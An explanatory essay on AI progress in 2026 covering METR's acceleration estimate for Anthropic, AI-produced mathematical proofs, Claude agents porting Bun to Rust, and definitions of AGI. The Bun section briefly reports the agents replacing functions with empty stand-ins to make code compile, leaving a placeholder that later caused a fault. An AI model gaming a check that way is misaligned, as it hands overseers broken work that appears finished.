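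Compute used while answering has a similar limit. Toby Ord has argued that much of the gain from reasoning models comes from letting them think for longer, which users must pay for on every task. The effect of longer thinking is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because the training teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. More thinking also doesn't help indefinitely. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its time horizon hardly changed.

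In early 2026, some forecasters therefore expected progress to return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also thought 2026 would be a bit slower than 2025. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he instead forecast that 2026 would be "a decent amount faster". He now expected laboratories to substantially increase training compute, probably mostly in pretraining, and thought better harnesses would improve the models' performance on very large tasks.

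The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. This is evidence against the forecast, but not necessarily against the reasoning behind it. The boost from reinforcement learning may have faded as predicted while something else replaced it, or it may not have reached its limit yet. Laboratories rarely publish how they divide their compute, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

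### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like a candidate for that something else. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, from internal and public benchmarks. On its chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos about 161 two months later. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

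The size of the implied acceleration depends on where the new trend starts. When Anthropic put the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. When it put the break at Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the earlier rate. Moving the break by one model more than doubles the apparent acceleration, so most of the larger figure comes from Mythos alone.

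There were other reasons for caution. Outside estimates put Mythos close to the trend on Epoch's version of the index. Todd had heard that even these were slightly too high, because Anthropic had fixed its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's tests later put Mythos's 80% time horizon modestly above trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the earlier trend. If Anthropic had found a better way to train all its models, one might have expected Opus 4.7 to benefit too, unless its training was already too far along.

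That pattern fits a larger model better than a general change of pace. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Opus, so Todd inferred that it might be about five times as large. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had trained it with about 10^27 calculations, roughly fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4. His figure is rough because he based it on the company's overall supply of chips, but it is close to Epoch's long-run trend in training compute for that date. A training run of that size could be ordinary for the field and still be an unusually big step for Anthropic.

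Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers. It said it had interviewed those researchers and that they had made the gains without significant help from AI. It kept the details secret because they would help competitors. If Anthropic is right, Mythos was not an early product of AI-assisted research, although a model that good could speed up later research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

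METR then looked at what came after. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic and used them mostly to analyse the data. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

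For its main estimate, METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

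The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows the results when METR changes its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the scores about equally well, so the interval makes the 1.9 look more precise than it is. The final judgement also draws on evidence other than benchmarks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

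METR's claim is also narrower than some headlines suggested. While AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, METR's claim concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

### A step at Mythos or a lasting change?

The AECI is Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic chooses the benchmarks. If the company also trains its models with those kinds of tasks in mind, their scores could rise faster than their general ability. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes differences between high scores unreliable.

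METR's lower figure of 1.4 times for all developers could support this suspicion, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. These explanations have opposite implications for the 1.9 figure, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right. A slow period before October 2025 would also inflate the ratio, and some of Anthropic's later speed came from catching up with its rivals.

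A single jump at Mythos could also be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump, but he was always sceptical of it and argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Their capabilities kept rising faster than the old trend after the jump, and including the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. This is still consistent with dprkay's intermediate version, in which a jump is followed by a smaller acceleration.

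Including unreleased models can distort the measured rate of progress if they are dated differently from released ones. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and releases it two months later. An analyst who uses release dates for the first two models and the internal date for a third, unreleased one will find gaps of four months and then two. The rate of progress will seem to have doubled, though it hasn't changed. METR could avoid this error because Anthropic told it when each model became available to most employees, so it could date released and unreleased models the same way.

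The same example shows how public releases can mislead in the other direction. If a laboratory holds its models back for longer, the public trend slows even if its internal progress doesn't. If it then releases several months of progress at once, users experience a leap. Willison's second inflection point was partly this kind of leap, since Anthropic announced Mythos two months before the public could use Fable 5.

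### How much of it was due to AI?

AI's contribution to AI research was already disputed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes some observers who saw AI tools in the laboratories as a sign that fully automated research was coming, and others who saw them as a mundane extension of existing software.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, but with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff mentioned "signs of life". Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share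 of the acceleration, and another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 80% figure is harder to assess than the 1.9 figure because Anthropic removed most of METR's reasons for it. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not find the answer obvious.

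METR's supporters can reply that it kept control of its conclusions, disclosed that redactions affected them, and had little reason to flatter Anthropic. It also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked that member's work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, particularly for anyone worried about the speed of progress, but it means everyone else has to rely on METR's word.

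METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, while AI dominated by October 2026. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 80% applies only to the current acceleration. If the pace was about twice the old one throughout, the boost from other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This could happen if, for instance, gains from a large training run gave way to gains from faster research, but it would be a convenient coincidence. The scores are too noisy to show whether the pace was constant.

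Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI made the researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress S depends on research labour L and research compute R:

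S = L^0.55 × R^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress also doubles, an increase of 100%. Doubling labour alone would increase it by 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), and doubling compute alone by 37%. The remaining 17 percentage points come from doubling both together. Counted this way, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli concludes.

The argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, without a measurement of what the company did. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still contributed to the gains. The distinction between extra compute and AI assistance matters more for the future, because a company can run out of chips for its researchers even while its AI keeps improving.

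### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

A separate check is to work out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress, and then judge whether that much help is believable. Cotra does this in three steps.

First, better algorithms have to make up for compute that isn't growing any faster. In the earlier example, effective compute rose 15-fold in a year. Doubling that pace on a log scale means a 225-fold rise (15²). If training compute still triples, algorithms must provide a 75-fold gain instead of a fivefold one, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast (ln 75 / ln 5). Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up is real and due to AI.

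Algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally and only labour becomes more productive, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour productivity. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast would then require labour to become about 4 to 9 times as productive.

Finally, ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra settles on a speedup of about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty, meaning that each researcher would do everything ten times as fast, not that each would become a team of ten.

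She points out that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji and people are poor judges of their own time savings. Outside estimates for the spring were much lower. Redwood Research guessed about 1.55 times for Mythos, and Kwa calculated about 2.5 times from the code Anthropic's engineers produced.

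To get from there to 10 in half a year, AI's usefulness to researchers would have had to grow several-fold. That is possible, given how quickly the models improved and how much more freely staff could use them than the public can. But it is at least as plausible that the spring estimates were too low, that AI's share of the acceleration is below 80%, or that the formula overstates how much labour research needs. I therefore trust the doubling somewhat more than the claim that AI caused most of it.

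### The forecasts that proved too low

If METR's central estimate is right, several careful people underestimated progress. Greenblatt had forecast that progress would become only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster during 2026. Todd calculated in the spring that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make progress about 1.2 times faster, too little to explain Mythos. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and a doubling by October was several months ahead of AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

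Mowshowitz says he was not surprised and that others should not have been either. He has a point, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Opus 5.5. But that estimate came from the same company and probably from much of the same data, so the two figures are not independent.

Anthropic's public wording also erred on the low side. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than 2. Brinsa describes a private version of the same report with a central estimate just below 2. In that account, the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

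The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any of the errors involved, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. It requires the company to treat progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

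The research group Forethought considers whether AI could sustain such an acceleration on existing hardware by finding enough software improvements. In a simple version of the argument, each doubling of the total research ever done doubles software efficiency r times, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, but if r is below 1, each takes longer and the acceleration fades unless more chips are added.

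That model leaves out the compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks has been driving progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but the material Anthropic removed includes METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

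## What have recent models achieved that earlier ones could not?

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with Anthropic's acceleration, because Anthropic removed them. But they can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, regardless of how anyone felt about the model that wrote it.

This kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. Companies announce successes and rarely list failures. People help the models to varying degrees, and some results take far more computing power than others. A finished proof shows that a model can do something at least once, but showing that an earlier model could not would require testing it on the same problem with the same help and computing power.

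### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations like these:

x − y = 1, y − z = 1, x − z = 3

The variables are whole numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around after some number p, as hours do on a clock. The first two equations imply that x − z is 2, so at most two of the three equations can hold.

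If some assignment satisfies every equation in a large system, it is easy to find, because choosing a value for one variable fixes the values of those connected to it. The conjecture is that when some assignment satisfies only 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard for large enough p. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most researchers believe is impossible.

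The result matters because it limits how closely some problems can be approximated. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People took longer to understand it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reactions in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors. By the end of October,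 she had studied the proof with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and was giving talks on it. She still considered the new code the main innovation.

Aaronson also gives a success rate, which is rare for announcements of this kind. OpenAI had tried the unreleased model on about 4,000 problems, and it solved roughly 10% of them, using about three hours of heavy computing per solved problem. The publicly available GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of FrontierMath Erdős, though the problems and budgets were different.

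Not all of the 372 results came with a Lean proof, and OpenAI withdrew some partial progress on the Hodge conjecture because of a sign error. The release also made progress look more abrupt than it was, because outsiders saw everything at once. Fortnow links to files whose names date the Unique Games proof to 23 September and a matrix multiplication result to 2 October.

### VP ≠ VNP

Seven weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It compares two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

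determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are sums of the same products and differ only in the signs. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in roughly 20³ = 8,000 steps. The best known methods for the permanent take around 2^20 steps, or about a million, and each extra row roughly doubles the work.

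Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it eventually exceeds every polynomial in n, such as n³ or n^100. VP is the class of polynomials that can be computed efficiently in this sense, and VNP is a class that contains both VP and the permanent.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of steps. With logarithms to base 2 and c a positive constant, it is

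2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

If c were 1, the exponent of n would be 2 for a grid with 256 rows, 3 for one with about 134 million rows, and 4 for one with 2^64 rows. The exponent grows very slowly but without limit, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number, which is enough to prove the conjecture. The true value could still be anywhere between this bound and 2^n.

Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the proof and wrote the paper, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. It also notes that Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one described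 in the paper. A person has to compare the definitions, which is much less work than checking 70 pages of argument.

Specialists found the techniques more familiar than those in the Unique Games proof. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof splits into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalisation, a method he surveyed in 2000. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book" but describes the compression step before it as highly nontrivial. Neither VP≠VNP proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate research programme aimed at this question. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, relays from New Scientist that Tom Gur of Cambridge, however, thought the result went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Even so, the originality lay mostly in finding a route that people had missed for 47 years, whereas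 the Unique Games proof introduced a strange new object.

### Research mathematics a year earlier

Aaronson had described an earlier model, GPT-5, helping him with a proof about quantum computing in September 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its early attempts were wrong, and he had to explain why before it gave him something better. He thought it could help an expert get unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper".

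Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) described AI as useful for proving new results, but said that no single result was a "world-beating breakthrough". In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

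In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The effort used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, far more than the October results required. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

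The most impressive of these results came from models that were not publicly available at the time, but at least one good example came from a released model. In November, three computer scientists published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the input and doesn't use randomness. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The three said that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that they had verified and simplified them.

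In fourteen months, models went from helping with one step to producing whole proofs of famous conjectures. That is a large change, and a user's mood can't explain it, but it doesn't show that the models' underlying ability jumped. A proof, like a coding agent's task, needs every essential step to succeed, so steady gains in reliability can produce a sudden run of solved problems.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

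Bun is a popular set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines and the translation took 11 days.

Sumner guided the work closely. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each task, one copy wrote or fixed code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days, read many of the changes himself and revised the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the copies interfered with one another's unsaved work. Later,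 when he told them to get everything to compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins.

Sumner could check the result because Bun already had a large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The suite made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems, and he merged the new version only after every test had passed. Nineteen known faults still got through, and all have since been fixed. One was a placeholder Claude had left, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

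The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Like Karpathy's estimate of a weekend, this is hard to check, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun. The program itself is easier to verify, since Claude Code has used the Rust version since June and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy.

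The port is weaker evidence about what earlier models couldn't do. Sumner used an early version of Fable 5, but he also used a Claude Code feature for coordinating many agents, and he says he would otherwise have had to build his own harness. Translation also suits AI unusually well, because the old program specifies exactly what the new one should do. Designing Bun originally required many decisions that nobody could have made by running a test suite.

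### Bugs found by AI

Code review also produces checkable results. In the Bun project, each reviewer saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the code, which compiled and looked plausible, would release a piece of memory while another component was still using it, then release it again. Errors like this can crash a program and sometimes make it vulnerable to attack.

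After the port, Bun's team completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It also set up a tool that feeds Bun many unusual inputs and sends any failure to Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a fix for people to review. By July, Claude had proposed about 15 fixes this way.

A bug report is convincing if someone can trigger the bug. But a list of confirmed bugs doesn't show how many the model missed, so it is much better evidence that the model can find flaws than that the remaining code is safe.

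### How the proofs changed forecasts

Even specialists did not foresee some of AI's recent proofs. In a June post on Computational Complexity (2026), Fortnow saw a "huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the Clay Institute's prize problems. Three months later, OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the prize problems. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch was similarly surprised by a result on matrix multiplication. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and in October OpenAI reduced the best known upper bound on ω from about 2.371 to 2.25. Gasarch expected either a further improvement or a long wait that would make him suspect 2.25 was optimal. In late November, OpenAI proved that it was, a possibility that Gasarch admits had never occurred to him (Computational Complexity, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, 2026).

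Fortnow has since given up predicting what AI will prove next, with one exception. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he still doesn't expect P versus NP to be solved in his lifetime. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and he argues that researchers have no good approach to it. A commenter replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people have solved other problems that once looked hopeless.

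Dwarkesh Patel (2026) drew a much broader conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

The first of his two main reasons is that AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. Besides METR's assessment, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. He also cites the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most, whose daily use of coding agents rose over the summer from around $1,000 each to more than $7,000.

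Patel's second reason is the progress in mathematics. Toby Ord had objected that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI lab mostly wants to know which method trains a better model. He thinks someone persistent enough could find many improvements by connecting existing ideas. He cites an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

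Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He says he differs from people with shorter timelines mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed supply of chips and data. He thinks the evidence that it could is too weak for confidence, and without such a feedback loop he sees no reason to expect ten years of progress in six months.

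Erdil still expects a lot from AI in the near term. He predicts that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### From checkable work to all work

A reliable check makes a model much more useful, because it allows many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Over k attempts, its chance of finding a solution is

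1 − 0.99^k

| Attempts | Chance of a correct answer with a perfect check | Chance if we pick an answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Lean checks each attempt, so the model can fail 299 times and still deliver a proof, whereas without a check we would have to guess which of its 300 answers was right. If a check accepts every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones, only about a third of the answers it accepts will be correct. Bun's test suite was an excellent check, but it still missed 19 faults. A business plan or a legal strategy may have no comparable test until years later.

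Reinforcement learning relies on such checks too. For both reasons, success in mathematics doesn't imply similar success at work that is hard to check, and the models METR tested did much worse on tasks that required judgement. Patel agrees that current models can't simply take over white-collar work. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the models' inability to learn as people do still limits their productivity.

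His forecast therefore depends on AI first automating AI research, because much of that work is checkable, and the resulting systems then learning to do everything else. The first step is plausible. A laboratory can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient, and the gains at Anthropic suggest that AI already helps with such work. But Lean can check a proposed proof with little computation, whereas testing 300 ideas for training a model may require 300 training runs. An idea that works in a small run may also fail at a larger scale.

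There is much less evidence for the second part. The proofs don't show how much progress better algorithms can bring without more chips, which is Erdil's main doubt. They also don't show whether faster AI research would lead to the kind of learning that Patel says is missing.

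## How has the AGI threshold been defined, and do current models meet it?

The proofs of autumn 2026 count heavily towards AGI under some definitions and barely matter under others. Researchers have proposed recognising AGI by a system's conversation, paid work, rank among skilled adults, profile of mental abilities, speed of learning, or achievements on its own. A model can pass one of these tests years before another, so we have to judge each one separately.

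### Conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Turing intended the test to be very general, because the interrogator can bring up almost any subject.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI side by side. To check that they could spot a weak opponent, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The results cover 1,023 games:

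| AI | Given a persona to play? | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person more often than the 50% expected from guessing. But this happened only when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators also asked fairly easy questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

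GPT-4.5 fixed 38% of the software bugs in OpenAI's launch tests, so a model can evidently pass this version of the test while being unreliable at technical work. Jones and Bergen say the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without being noticed, and they leave open whether it measures general intelligence.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a later experiment in Finnish, had a similar result, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The study subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of games, which gives a score of 0.03, where 0 means guessing and 1 means always being right. With so few games, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.36, so the judges may have been noticeably better than chance.

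### Economic work

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It specifies no test, so anyone who applies it must decide how to count work and whether to include physical jobs. If physical work made up 40% of the value of all work and AI could do none of it, AI would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the remaining work (50/60) to reach "most". If only mental work counted, just over half of it would be enough.

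An October 2026 article in EconoTimes treats it as an open question whether GPT-6 Astra meets the AGI threshold, and notes that OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, the company's benchmark of professional tasks. Even a high score would not settle the question, because OpenAI's Charter also requires a high degree of autonomy. Epoch AI's November test is more relevant, and no model in it met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The test covered only one employer, whose work is unusual, but the result is poor for models that are supposed to outperform people at most jobs.

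OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered defining AGI financially, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects this definition because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also be worth billions.

### Graded levels

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels in *Levels of AGI*. They ranked AI against adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation system competes with people who can translate:

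| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can reach a level in one narrow field or across a wide range of mental tasks. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals at the time as "Emerging" general systems, and thought no general system had yet reached "Competent".

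That rating is now out of date, and updating it would require deciding how many tasks a model must do well on to reach a level. A model might beat 90% of skilled adults on 60% of tasks but fall below the median on the other 40%. It would rate as "Expert" if a simple majority of tasks were enough, but not even as "Competent" if 80% were required.

### A profile of mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they borrow from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built up by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. The team chose ten domains and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

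| Domain | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
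| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own points. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction (2 points), planning (1) and understanding what other people know or believe (2). It earned 2 of the 4 points for induction and missed the 1 point for adapting to feedback. The framework provides task descriptions and examples instead of a fixed test, so anyone can grade a model by hand, but graders may reach different totals.

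The 57% score is out of date because it describes GPT-5 in its automatic mode, and OpenAI has released many models since. Researchers still use the old scores, as in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November. Newer models would almost certainly score higher on reasoning, because Hendrycks and colleagues include in that category the kind of puzzle on which models have improved most.

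Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory perhaps the most significant bottleneck, but it would be awkward to grade in a current system. One of their sample questions asks an assistant to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation. A model whose harness saves notes could answer it easily. But they also warn against "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to make up for a missing ability, creating an illusion of generality. Their main example is a model that keeps a huge amount of text in its context window because it can't learn from experience. A grader would have to decide whether saved notes count as memory or as another workaround.

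The total score can also hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks in everything else but no points for memory storage would score 90%, yet Hendrycks and colleagues say such a system would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights for the same reason, since 90% on processing speed earns 9 points even if the system can't retain anything new.

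*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks for an alternative to the ordinary average. One candidate is the geometric mean, which punishes uneven profiles:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

Here each x is a domain score as a percentage. Because GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, its geometric mean is also zero. If it earned a single point there, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 49%. A model's "AGI score" therefore depends heavily on how much the formula penalizes its weakest domain, and psychology doesn't settle which formula to use.

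Google DeepMind published its own cognitive framework in March 2026. It also has ten parts, but they include attention, social cognition, executive functions (such as planning and resisting a first impulse) and metacognition (knowing what one knows). Evaluators would give the same tasks to a model and a representative sample of adults, then show where the model falls within the human range on each ability. DeepMind published no model scores with the framework and invited outside researchers to build some of the missing tests.

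### Learning new tasks

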